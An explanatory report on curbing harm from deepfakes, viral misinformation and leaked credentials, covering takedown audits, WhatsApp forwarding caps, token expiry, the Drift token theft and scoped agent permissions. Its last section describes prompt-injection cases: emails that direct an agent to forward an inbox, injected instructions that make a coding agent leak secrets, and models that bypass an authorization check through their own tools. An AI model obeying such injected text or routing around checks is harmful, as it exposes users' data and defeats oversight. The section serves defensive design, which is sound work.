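The clearest measurement of removal times predates the American deadline. In 2024, Li and colleagues generated nude images of five women who don't exist, using face recognition and image searches to check that the women didn't resemble any real person. They posted each image ten times from ten new X accounts, 50 posts in all. They reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, then monitored the posts for 21 days.

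X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, and removed none of the other 25. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the other five. In a pretest, reporting one copy of a picture left its duplicate online, even when the same account had posted both.

The contrast is probably too large to be due to chance, although X handled reports in batches, so the 25 removals weren't independent decisions. The posts averaged only eight views, and X might respond differently to a picture that is spreading fast. The test covers only one platform at one time.

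Copyright isn't a general solution, despite its perfect score. A victim can use it only if she owns the rights to the picture, usually because she took it herself, and she often won't own the rights to a deepfake made by a stranger. X also passes the name and address in the complaint to the person who posted the picture, who may be the abuser.

Newer tests have looked at whether victims can file a takedown request at all. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. X now has a reporting option that names the Take It Down Act. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account. Indicator didn't post any images, so its results can't be compared with the removal rates from 2024.

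Enforcement since May has mostly targeted the worst sites. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools because they appeared to have no removal process (FTC press release, 2026). It had already reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. Federal authorities also seized two websites that published sexual deepfakes, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law. In September, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints from people whose requests have gone unanswered for 48 hours.

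None of this measures how often large platforms meet the deadline. Repeating the 2024 audit with the new reporting option would measure this directly, without needing pictures of any real victim.

### False reports and over-removal

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the American law encourages platforms to remove pictures without asking questions. She worries that people will use it against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. She also expects uneven enforcement, with little pressure on companies close to the government.

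The incentives favour removal. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every wrongful refusal, refusing would cost the platform about $2,650 on average. Removing the picture would cost almost nothing, because the act protects platforms from liability for good-faith removals even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Enforcement is far less certain in practice, but careful review also costs money, and the act gives the poster no procedure for contesting the removal.

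Supporters can reply that platforms did nothing for victims when removal was voluntary. Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, concludes in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also easier to undo than leaving a fake nude up, because a platform can restore the picture later but can't make people forget a fake they have already seen.

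This is a good argument for a legal duty, but less clearly for a fixed 48-hour limit, because the copyright law that X obeyed within 25 hours requires only prompt removal. Li also warns that mandatory fast removal risks taking down other material, and that the law still leaves victims to search for the pictures, report them and start again when they reappear.

Over-removal could probably be fixed without giving up the deadline. A platform could hide the picture at once, tell the person who posted it, and restore it if an appeal succeeds. Penalties for knowingly false takedown requests would deter some abuse. The person in the picture would need protection during an appeal, since the uploader may be the one who made the fake.

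India's rule is harder to defend on these grounds. It covers every kind of unlawful content, including political posts, and its three-hour deadline gives platforms little time to question a government order. The legal publisher Chambers raises concerns about due process, free expression and whether companies can comply. Applying the three-hour limit only to intimate images would avoid much of that risk, because a moderator can usually recognise a nude picture far more quickly than a lawyer can decide whether a political post is illegal.

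## WhatsApp's forwarding limits and other brakes on sharing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so it can't look for fakes and take them down. Since 2018, it has instead limited how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, whatever the message contains.

### How the limits tightened

WhatsApp began limiting forwarding after false rumours about child abductors led mobs in India to kill people. In July 2018, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test to limit forwarding for all users, with a lower limit of five chats in India. Fortune (2018) reported that the limit elsewhere was 20 chats. In India, the company also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos. On 21 January 2019, WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to everyone.

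Later that year, it added a double-arrow label to messages that were more than five forwards away from their original sender, as Dixit reported in *WhatsApp Is Now Letting Users Know When A Message Has Been Forwarded*. In April 2020, Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* announced that users could forward these messages to only one chat at a time. A chat can be one person or a whole group, so WhatsApp added a limit for groups in 2022. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows WhatsApp's test versions, users can send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time.

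### Counting forwards without reading them

Each message carries its own hidden counter, which doesn't record who wrote the message or passed it on, as WABetaInfo explains. When someone forwards a clip, the process works roughly like this:

1. The app on the sender's phone reads the counter and adds one.
2. It encrypts the clip and the new count together and sends them to the next chat.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts both. If the count is high enough, the app shows the double arrow and allows only one chat per forward.

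The count stays encrypted on the way, so WhatsApp's servers don't need to see it.

The counter records the length of one chain, not the total number of copies. When a user forwards a new clip to five chats, all five copies have a count of 1. If everyone forwarded it to the maximum of five chats, 3,125 copies could have a count of 5 before the one-chat limit applied to any of them. If the same clip enters WhatsApp twice from outside, each copy starts its own count.

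Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Break the Chain*, looked for such gaps in about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. When WhatsApp had flagged a piece of media as "forwarded many times", 59% of its duplicates lacked the flag. Some of these copies may have been too early in their forwarding chains to need the flag, but the study concludes that users can easily get around the limits.

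### What a cap does to R

A cap lowers the reproduction number, R, only if some people would otherwise have exceeded it. If k is the number of chats a recipient wants to forward a clip to, and everyone forwards at most once, then:

R = average of (k or the cap, whichever is smaller)

Suppose 100 people receive the clip in one-to-one chats. Seventy don't forward it, 27 forward it to one chat each, and three forward it to 30 chats each.

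| Cap | Copies from the 27 | Copies from the three | R | Average total from one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 90 | 1.17 | Grows without limit |
| 20 chats | 27 | 60 | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 5 chats | 27 | 15 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 1 chat | 27 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 |

Every cap in the table leaves 97 of the 100 people unaffected. The other three made most of the copies, so even the loosest cap brings R below 1. If the same 117 copies had come from nearly everyone forwarding the clip once or twice, a cap of five would not have prevented any of them.

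Large groups undo much of this. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) found a median size of 104 members across nearly 6,000 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Suppose that, under the one-chat cap, one forward in ten goes to a group of that size and the rest go to single people. Each forward then reaches 0.9 + 0.1 × 103 = 11.2 people on average. If these recipients forward as readily as the original 100, R is 0.30 × 11.2, or about 3.4. Many group members will never open the clip or will have seen it already, but R stays above 1 if at least 25 of the 103 are new viewers.

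The cap applies to each forwarding action, so repeat forwarding weakens it too. Android Police (2020) notes that a user can select the message again and choose another chat. To reach 30 chats, someone has to forward the message six times under a cap of five and 30 times under a cap of one. That will probably deter a casual user, but not a paid campaign worker. If all three heavy forwarders persist, R returns to 1.17.

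### A 70% fall in highly forwarded messages

According to Meta, total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. Two weeks after introducing the one-chat limit, WhatsApp announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

This figure measures forwarding, not harm, so it would be the same if every lost message had been harmless. It also comes from a before-and-after comparison in an unusual month. Meta introduced the limit after forwarding surged early in the pandemic, and part of the fall may be due to that surge ending.

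Lowering R by only about a quarter, from 0.9 to 0.67, would be enough to cut the number of copies by 70%.

Some forwards may have moved to other apps. WhatsApp told the German broadcaster DW that it is the only messaging service to have limited forwards to curb viral sharing. If that is right, a user annoyed by the limit can send the same clip through a competitor's app, and WhatsApp's figures won't include it.

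### Stopping a message or delaying it

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated different forwarding limits on real networks of public political groups. They had joined 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia around elections, and they linked any two groups that shared a member. In the simulation, one random user posts a message to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups is exposed to it, and each exposed person has a fixed chance of becoming a sharer in each round.

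They compared caps of 5, 20 and 256 groups. A message could reach the entire network within 60 rounds under any of these caps, but lower caps slowed it down. The slowdown was about a factor of ten according to the results section, but up to a factor of 100 according to the conclusion, for a cap of five compared with WhatsApp's original limit of 256.

The finding that caps only delay a message comes partly from an assumption in the model. Nobody in the basic version loses interest, so a message will eventually reach everyone in a connected network, even if people share it very rarely. When Melo and colleagues gave the message a limited lifetime, with a cap of five and a 10% chance of sharing, it reached more than half of users if it lasted 100 rounds and almost all of them if it lasted 150. Delaying a message can therefore limit its reach, because a clip that needs 300 rounds to spread widely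 won't do so if people tire of it after 100.

Whether the delay is long enough varied greatly by country. In a simulation that used the real gaps between posts and again a cap of five, the message reached 60% of Indian users within 200 minutes. It took about two days to reach half of users in Brazil and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. The Indian data included more automated, spam-like posting, which probably explains some of the speed. About 80% of the images in the real data disappeared within two days, which is enough time for a message to spread widely in India but not in Indonesia.

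All these simulations predate the one-chat limit. *Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024) examined 1,600 Indian groups after that limit took effect and found that the largest cascades mainly came from repeated forwarding down a chain, whereas on public platforms they mostly come from one post reaching many people at once. The study attributes this to WhatsApp's limits, which is plausible, but it has no data from before the limits for comparison.

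Liu and colleagues give a better idea of current forwarding chains. From the times at which messages appeared in their sample, they estimated that each group receiving a piece of viral misinformation passed it to 3.68 further groups on average. A group can exceed the one-chat cap because several members can each forward the message once. The chains were nearly five steps deep.

These are estimates from a sample that the researchers assume covers about 2% of groups. When they tested the method on simulated short chains, it overestimated their depth by 17–25%.

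### Do AI-made falsehoods spread further?

None of these studies separately measures how the limits affect AI-made messages. Such messages were rare in viral WhatsApp content from Indian villages in late 2023, making up fewer than a dozen of more than 2,000 items, but they have become much more common since. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, now regards AI-made media as a central tool of disinformation. Fact-checks that identified AI-made falsehoods rose from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025, according to Agência Brasil (2026), though the count also depends on what fact-checkers choose to investigate.

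The best comparisons of how widely AI-made and other posts spread come from X. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 misleading posts, 6,024 of which contained AI-generated content. All had a correction from Community Notes, a system in which X users write notes and the platform displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful. After adjusting for topic, media type, account size and other factors, the researchers found that AI-made posts got 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views than the other misleading posts.

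In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found the same tendency in more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with pictures or video. They counted a post as viral if it was in the top 1% for interactions that month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as in the whole sample, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. Likes accounted for most of the difference. Genuine footage with a false caption drew relatively more replies and reposts.

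So AI-made falsehoods appear to spread somewhat further than others, but the difference in sharing is modest. Because a post's repost count covers its whole chain, an increase in R from 0.9 to about 0.91 would produce 16% more reposts. Both studies also miss fakes that no user flagged, which may be the most convincing ones. In the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, a language model rated the AI-made posts as less believable on average, and they were more often about entertainment. Some people may have shared them as jokes.

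A forwarding cap works the same way whether or not a message contains AI-generated content, since it doesn't depend on anyone recognising AI. But AI makes it easier to start new forwarding chains. If someone made a thousand variants of a clip, each would have its own counter starting at zero, and the cap would limit only how far each variant spreads.

### Prompts and warnings before sharing

A forced delay lowers R only if some people change their minds or lose interest while they wait. As with labels, even a small effect could matter. At an R of 0.9, persuading one in ten would-be sharers to stop would roughly halve the average total.

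WhatsApp has a mild version of this. When a user is about to forward a message that has already been passed on many times, the app notifies them that it will carry the "forwarded many times" label. Dixit describes the notice as part of the 2019 update but doesn't report how it affected sharing. The notice is also a weak warning, because British users interviewed about the tags often misunderstood them, and a true message can get the label as easily as a false one.

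Community Notes on X give some idea of how much a well-timed warning might reduce sharing. In the company's pilot tests, cited by Chrysidis and colleagues, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. A later analysis of the full rollout found no significant fall in engagement, probably because notes appeared too late. In Chrysidis and colleagues' own data, the median time before someone proposed a note was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. At most 36% of the posts with AI-made videos got a note that raters agreed was helpful.

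This is a reason to combine the two. Jee (2020), in *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation*, describes the aim of the one-chat limit as giving the truth time to catch up. In the Indian simulation, most users had seen the message more than seven hours before a typical first note would have appeared on X. In Brazil and Indonesia, a correction could have arrived before most people had seen the claim.

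### Lower ranking and lost payments

Public platforms can also slow AI content by recommending it less or refusing to pay for it. Several adopted such rules in 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* lists these changes:

- LinkedIn added a button for reporting "AI slop" on 30 July and began using classifiers to recommend such posts less.
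- Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, from 2 August.
- YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January under its policy on "inauthentic content", and in July clarified which videos can't earn money.

The headline overstates the trend. The measures listed for TikTok, Meta and Google are about disclosure, and Reddit leaves the matter to individual communities. Facebook's separate limit on the reach of unlabelled AI posts, mentioned earlier, does count as demotion.

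These measures have been announced, but no one has yet published their effects on spread. The 4.7 billion views of the closed YouTube channels are a lifetime total, so they don't show how many future views the closures prevented or how many went to similar channels instead.

Lowering a clip's ranking should reduce R because fewer people see each copy. Removing payments should leave R unchanged but reduce the number of chains that start, because people have less reason to make the clips. Cutting payments should work best against people who publish in bulk for money and hardly at all against a political campaign.

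Both depend on recognising AI content. If platforms recognised a third of a clip's copies and lower ranking halved the onward sharing of those copies, an R of 0.9 would fall to 0.75 and the average total would fall from 10 to four, a large gain from imperfect detection. A third is the share of deepfakes that carried labels in the September audit, but the halving is an assumption that only platforms have the data to check.

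MIDiA Research's *Seems like AI slop* (2026) describes LinkedIn's new button as a way to crowdsource the training of its detection algorithm. It adds that LinkedIn has removed its own AI writing tool, which had encouraged the posts that members complain about. The risk is that members report writing they merely find bland, and the algorithm learns to demote posts by human authors with a formulaic style.

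Demoting AI content is also a poor substitute for demoting falsehoods. In data from Chrysidis and colleagues, genuine media with misleading captions made up 60% of misleading image posts and 76% of misleading video posts, while AI-made media made up 16% and 13%. A rule against AI content would miss the larger group and would also demote accurate content, such as an accurate animation made with a video generator.

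### True and urgent messages

A forwarding cap restricts useful messages, such as flood warnings, as well as rumours. Meta acknowledged this drawback when it introduced the one-chat limit, noting that people also forward useful information, funny videos and prayers, and had been using WhatsApp to organise public support for health workers.

The tightest limit applies mostly to harmless messages. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker classify viral messages from late 2023. Of the 1,777 they report by type, 1,149 (65%) were normal content such as greetings, news and advertising, and 628 were misinformation, hate speech or propaganda. But the limit applies to few messages overall, since only about 1.5% of those in their forwarding data had a forwarding count of five or more.

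The effect on harmful messages is probably larger than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, but this compares viral harmful messages with mostly non-viral normal ones. The fairer comparison is with viral normal messages, and that ratio is nearly two. Since a third of viral messages are harmful, they would account for about half of the people reached at that ratio.

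Most harmless messages, such as good-morning pictures, also lose little by arriving late. Someone with urgent news can still write to a group directly or forward a fresh message to several people at once. Public bodies can also message people who ask them for information. Meta says the World Health Organization and more than 20 national health ministries had sent hundreds of millions of messages this way.

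The objection is strongest for a true warning that starts with an ordinary person and is useful for only a few hours. After five forwards, it may still need several more to reach the people who need it most. WhatsApp could exempt warnings from verified emergency services without reading anyone's messages, if forwarded copies carried proof of who first sent them. The exemption wouldn't cover a warning from a neighbour who sees the river rising before the authorities do.

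## Exposed keys and tokens: expiry and revocation

A service that issues keys can disable every copy of a leaked key by no longer accepting it. WhatsApp can slow the spread of a clip, but it can't disable the copies people already have.

### Why a stolen key works

Most keys and tokens work for whoever holds them. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, call such a credential a bearer token, because the bearer doesn't have to prove anything beyond having it. If a thief copies the invoice agent's key, the accounting service can't tell from the key who is using it.

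OAuth is a common standard for giving a program access to an account at another service without sharing the account's password. Under OAuth, the invoice agent would usually hold two tokens. It sends an access token with every request, and that token expires after a short time, such as an hour. The agent then uses a refresh token to get a new access token, so nobody has to log in again.

Unlike revocation, expiry works even if nobody notices a theft. Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, either on a schedule or, for renewal tokens, at every renewal. A service can also tie a token to a private key that stays on one device. The device proves it has the key with each request, so a copy of the token is useless on its own.

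### Ten days with a stolen credential

Suppose a thief copies a credential from the invoice agent's machine, and the company discovers the theft ten days later and revokes everything at once. A key that never expires gives the thief 240 hours of access, while a one-hour access token gives at most one hour, and half an hour on average if the theft happens at a random moment.

But a program that stores an access token usually stores the renewal token too. A thief who copies both can get a new access token every hour for ten days, so the short expiry doesn't stop the thief. Even after the company revokes the renewal token, the last access token may keep working for up to an hour. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, warned in January 2025 that renewal tokens attract thieves because they carry all the access a program has received. Programs that can keep a secret must also present it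 to renew a token, but a thief who has copied everything on the machine has that secret too.

Rotation can reveal the theft. Suppose the agent renews every hour and the thief uses the stolen renewal token first. The service gives the thief a new renewal token and cancels the old one. Within an hour, the agent presents the old one, which shows that two parties hold the same token. The service can't tell which is the thief, so it revokes the current renewal token, and someone has to log the agent in again. The thief's last access token may work for another hour, so the thief could have access for about two hours in total.

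This works only if the agent is still running. If the agent has stopped and been forgotten, nobody presents the old token and the thief can keep renewing. A rule that cancels idle tokens doesn't help either, because the thief's renewals count as use. ServiceNow, which makes office automation software, describes renewal tokens with a fixed lifetime, a lifetime that each use extends, or no expiry. Of these, only a fixed lifetime would stop the thief if nobody noticed the theft.

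| What the thief copied | Longest possible access if the company revokes after ten days |
|---|---|
| Key that never expires | 240 hours |
| One-hour access token alone | 1 hour |
| Renewal token without rotation | 241 hours |
| Renewal token with rotation, agent renewing hourly | About 2 hours |
| Renewal token with rotation, agent no longer running | 241 hours |
| Token tied to a private key that the thief doesn't have | None |

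The last row applies only if the thief cannot get the private key. A thief who copies both the key and the token has full access again. Protected hardware can stop a thief from copying the key, but one who controls the machine may still be able to use the key there while the machine is online.

### Working keys on public websites

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys that anyone could read. They used an archive of page loads from September 2025 that holds everything a browser receives when it opens a site's home page, including program files. Their software flagged about two million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services. They then tested each one with a harmless request to the service, such as asking Amazon which account a key belongs to.

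Of the two million, 1,748 worked. These included 283 for Amazon's cloud, 277 for the payment company Stripe and 181 for OpenAI. They appeared on 9,804 websites, because a single key in a shared script can end up on thousands of sites. The true total must be higher, since the researchers tested only credentials for the 14 services, and the software recognised 557 types.

Most of the strings that failed weren't keys at all. The failures are informative for OpenAI's keys, though, because those have a distinctive format. The software found 1,037 strings in that format, and about 83% no longer worked, which Demir and colleagues attribute to earlier revocation or rotation. Many owners therefore do cancel their leaked keys, and the study is about those who hadn't.

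JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, contained 84% of the exposures. Developers often correctly keep a key in a private settings file, but the tool that packages the site for publication then copies the key into a public file. A company that scans only its source code won't find that copy. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the researchers' warnings, 39 had not known about the exposure.

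The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and for up to 60, which was as far back as the researchers looked. In the first month after exposure, the number of active credentials fell by only 10%. The 12-month average covers only keys that still worked in September 2025. It leaves out most keys that owners found and revoked within days, so a typical leak is probably shorter. But it understates how long the keys in the sample were exposed in total, because many stayed public after the count stopped.

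### Removing a key from a page doesn't revoke it

Demir and colleagues emailed the owners and reached 1,727 websites. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys they could find on the pages fell by about half, from 1,405 to 706. The number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The starting figures differ, probably because three services blocked some of the researchers' checks.

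Deleting a key from a page stops new visitors from finding it there, but anyone who copied it earlier or finds an old version of the page can still use it. The researchers traced the keys through archived pages going back five years. OpenAI keys disappeared from pages fastest, falling by 71% in two weeks, but many of the sites that removed one didn't revoke it.

A check after 172 days found that the number of exposed keys had risen again to 1,019, while the number that worked had dropped to 660. Demir and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental re-exposure, which could happen if the packaging tool copied the same setting into the next version of the site. Re-exposing a revoked key does no harm, but 56% of the keys that worked before the warnings still worked almost six months later.

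There was no comparison group of unwarned owners, but a fall of half in two weeks is so much faster than 10% in a month that the emails must have caused most of it. The emails were much more effective at getting keys removed from pages than at getting them cancelled.

GitGuardian found even slower progress with keys leaked in public code. It retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. At that pace, it would take nearly eight years for half of the remaining keys to stop working. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked keys, so it benefits from alarming figures, but retesting the same keys is a simple measurement, and the university study supports the same conclusion.

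The company found 28.65 million new secrets (keys, passwords and tokens) in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code submissions grew by 43%, so leaks per submission fell slightly. But leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105, much faster than code submissions grew.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Popular setup guides often have users paste a key into such a file, which exposes the key if they later publish the project with the file in it.

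### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To pass on the information it collects, it needs access to the businesses' accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft held the tokens that gave Drift this access. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

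In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google's finding that the thieves used the tokens to copy data out of Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and renewal tokens. Larsen said that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, as quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

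One advantage of revoking the tokens centrally was that it cut off access to hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts without each company having to discover the theft first. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), heard about it three days later.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the thieves also took tokens for other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. They used some of these to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, and Google revoked those tokens only after confirming this on 28 August. Salesloft couldn't revoke the ordinary keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to cancel the keys with each service themselves. In its first notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't tell them that anyone had stolen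 tokens, so the notice didn't help them act quickly.

Cloudflare's timeline shows how quickly data can be stolen. The intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days working out what was there. In the main theft, on 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. A non-renewable access token that expired after an hour would have interrupted the exploration, but it wouldn't have stopped a thief who already knew what to take. Even the 15-minute limit that Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends for access tokens would have given such a thief enough time.

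### Copied data doesn't expire

After Salesloft revoked the tokens, the thieves still had the support cases they had stolen. Some of those cases contained other credentials that customers had pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a group called ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets from the Drift theft to break into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. There is reason to doubt the claim, because Google's investigators had found no compelling evidence that ShinyHunters carried out the Drift theft. Gainsight's chief executive acknowledges in *What Can I Do Today?* that the company's logs don't go back far enough to establish how each token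 was accessed.

Some researchers have tried to make the data itself expire. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, in *Vanish* (2009), started from the problem that someone who wants to delete an old email doesn't know where all the copies are. Their program didn't need to find them. It worked in four steps:

1. It encrypted the message, so that nobody could read it without a particular encryption key.
2. It split this key into pieces and scattered them among many computers in a public file-sharing network.
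3. During a set period, such as eight hours, a recipient's software could collect enough pieces to rebuild the key and show the message.
4. The computers in the network then deleted their pieces. The encrypted copies still existed, but nobody could read them.

*Vanish* explains that the pieces of the key contained no link to the message, so a computer holding one couldn't find out what it was for.

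Boing Boing's *Vanish* (2009) notes that anyone with access could read a Vanish message until it expired, and could also save it as plain text or photograph the screen. In September 2009, two months after the release, scientists at the University of Texas at Austin showed that they could break the system by harvesting data from the file-sharing network before the data disappeared, according to *New digital security program doesn't protect as promised* (2009). The next month, the Vanish team at the University of Washington added defences that they estimated made such harvesting about a hundred times harder.

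Access tokens expire more reliably than this because the service that issued them checks the date. No service checks an encryption key, which works on any computer that holds the encrypted file, so one saved copy can still decrypt the file after all the others are deleted. One saved copy of the support cases also survives deletion of the rest, and reading it takes no key.

### Why operators keep long-lived keys

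An expired credential can break a working system. In a support thread titled *Retool token expires and doesn't auto-refresh tokens causing resource disconnection*, a user of Retool, a tool for building internal company software, describes a connection to Salesforce that failed about once a week, disrupting the company's operations until someone logged in again. Replit, whose AI tools build software, tells administrators in a troubleshooting guide to set Salesforce renewal tokens to stay valid until someone revokes them. This keeps the connection running but also creates the 241-hour case in the table.

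Rotation can itself cause outages. If an agent runs as several parallel processes that share a renewal token, one process may present a token that another has just replaced. The service can't distinguish this from theft, so it may cut off a healthy agent. Differences between services also cause problems. By default, ServiceNow doesn't update its record of a renewal token's expiry date when the token is used, which works for tokens with a fixed lifetime but not for tokens that last longer each time they are used.

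Revoking a key after a leak can be just as disruptive. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners kept their leaked keys because several systems relied on the same one. The most popular sites revoked keys less often than moderately popular ones, which fits this explanation. Other owners may have thought that deleting the key from the page was enough, or that the key was harmless. One defended a public Amazon key, arguing that it could only add data to a single stream and that hiding it behind another server would cost money for little benefit. That can be reasonable if the key's scope really is that narrow, but several owners who made similar claims were wrong about what their keys allowed.

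The incentives also favour leaving keys and tokens alone. An outage is immediate and everyone can see who caused it, whereas a theft may never happen, and much of the harm from one may fall on customers. This is a good argument for having the issuing service set the limits, and some services have started to. According to Lightico (2026), a Salesforce partner, Salesforce told its partners on 27 May 2026 to adopt rotation and a 30-day limit on idle renewal tokens by 25 June. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* presents rotation as a way to shorten the time a stolen token is useful. Shopify's *Action required* (2026) gives developers of all public apps for its online shops until 1 January 2027 to switch to access tokens that expire after 60 minutes.

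Docusign (2026), a maker of document-signing software, also lists a rule that limits renewals to approved network addresses. That rule would have blocked renewals from the rented servers in Cloudflare's logs, though perhaps not from inside Drift's own cloud environment, which the thieves had also entered. With rotation, Drift's next renewal would have revealed that someone else was using its tokens. Neither measure would have stopped a three-minute download by someone who already held a live access token.

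## Scoped permissions: limiting what an agent's access can be used for

A credential's scope determines how much harm it can do while it still works. A narrow scope also helps when a prompt injection makes the agent misuse a credential that nobody has stolen, a case that expiry and revocation don't address.

### One meeting, five limits

Suppose Maya asks an agent to read an email from her colleague Priya and book the meeting Priya proposes. The easiest way to set this up is to connect the agent to Maya's whole account, but the task needs far less:

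| Limit | Full account access | Access for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read, send, delete, change settings | Read email, create a calendar event |
| Data | Every message and file | Priya's messages from this week |
| Recipient | Anyone | Priya |
| Amount | Any number of invitations | One |
| Time | Until someone disconnects the agent | One hour |

If an email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the limit on actions prevents it, because this agent can't send email. If the email tells it to send the stranger a calendar invitation instead, the limit on recipients prevents that.

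An agent that can contact only approved recipients can still send them information it shouldn't. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this with a coding agent that had to upload reports to an approved service. When they cut off the agent's network access, no attack did any harm, but the agent completed only half of the ordinary test runs in the larger of two experiments. When they let a separate program send approved requests on the agent's behalf, the reports arrived again, but so did secrets that injected instructions had told the agent to include. A filter for known secrets let all the ordinary uploads through but missed two attacks in the larger experiment.

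Combinations of permitted actions are also hard to control. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that a token can allow an agent to "read documents" and "send email" but has no way to forbid it from leaking what it reads by email.

### Passing on a narrower permission

Maya's agent might hand the calendar work to a second agent, which has no need for her mailbox. Muruaga describes a scope as four sets: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action (A), the classes of data (D) and the forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is:

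(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The intersection (∩) contains only what is in both sets, and the union (∪) contains everything in either. Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, while prohibitions accumulate. If Maya's agent may read email and create events, and calendar agents in general may create and delete events, the second agent may only create events.

Software outside the model has to calculate what the first agent passes on, because an email that fooled the agent could also make it pass on too much. Outside software also has to check each action, because an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only text in the model's input, and other text can override it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tried eight attacks on 15 language models. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused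 only half the attacks.

The outside check also has to cover every route to an action. Kodathala placed one on a separate machine and connected two agent programs to it. When those programs kept their own built-in tools for files and the web, the model used those tools and bypassed the check. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement where the core of the operating system holds the list of permitted functions. A model fooled by attacks made 2,095 calls to functions outside its list, and the system refused them all.

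### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also tracks where each piece of information came from. Its design assumes that any model reading an untrusted email might be fooled, so it divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. Based on the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, Maya's request would go through these steps:

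1. A planning model reads Maya's request but none of her email. It writes a short program: find Priya's latest message, extract the proposed time and Priya's address, create an event and invite that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use Maya's email and calendar.
3. To extract the details, the interpreter gives the message to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model returns a time and an address.
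4. The interpreter tags both values with their sources and with the people who may read them. Anything computed from them gets tags too.
5. Before each action, the interpreter applies a rule to the action, its inputs and their tags. The rule either allows the action or blocks it.

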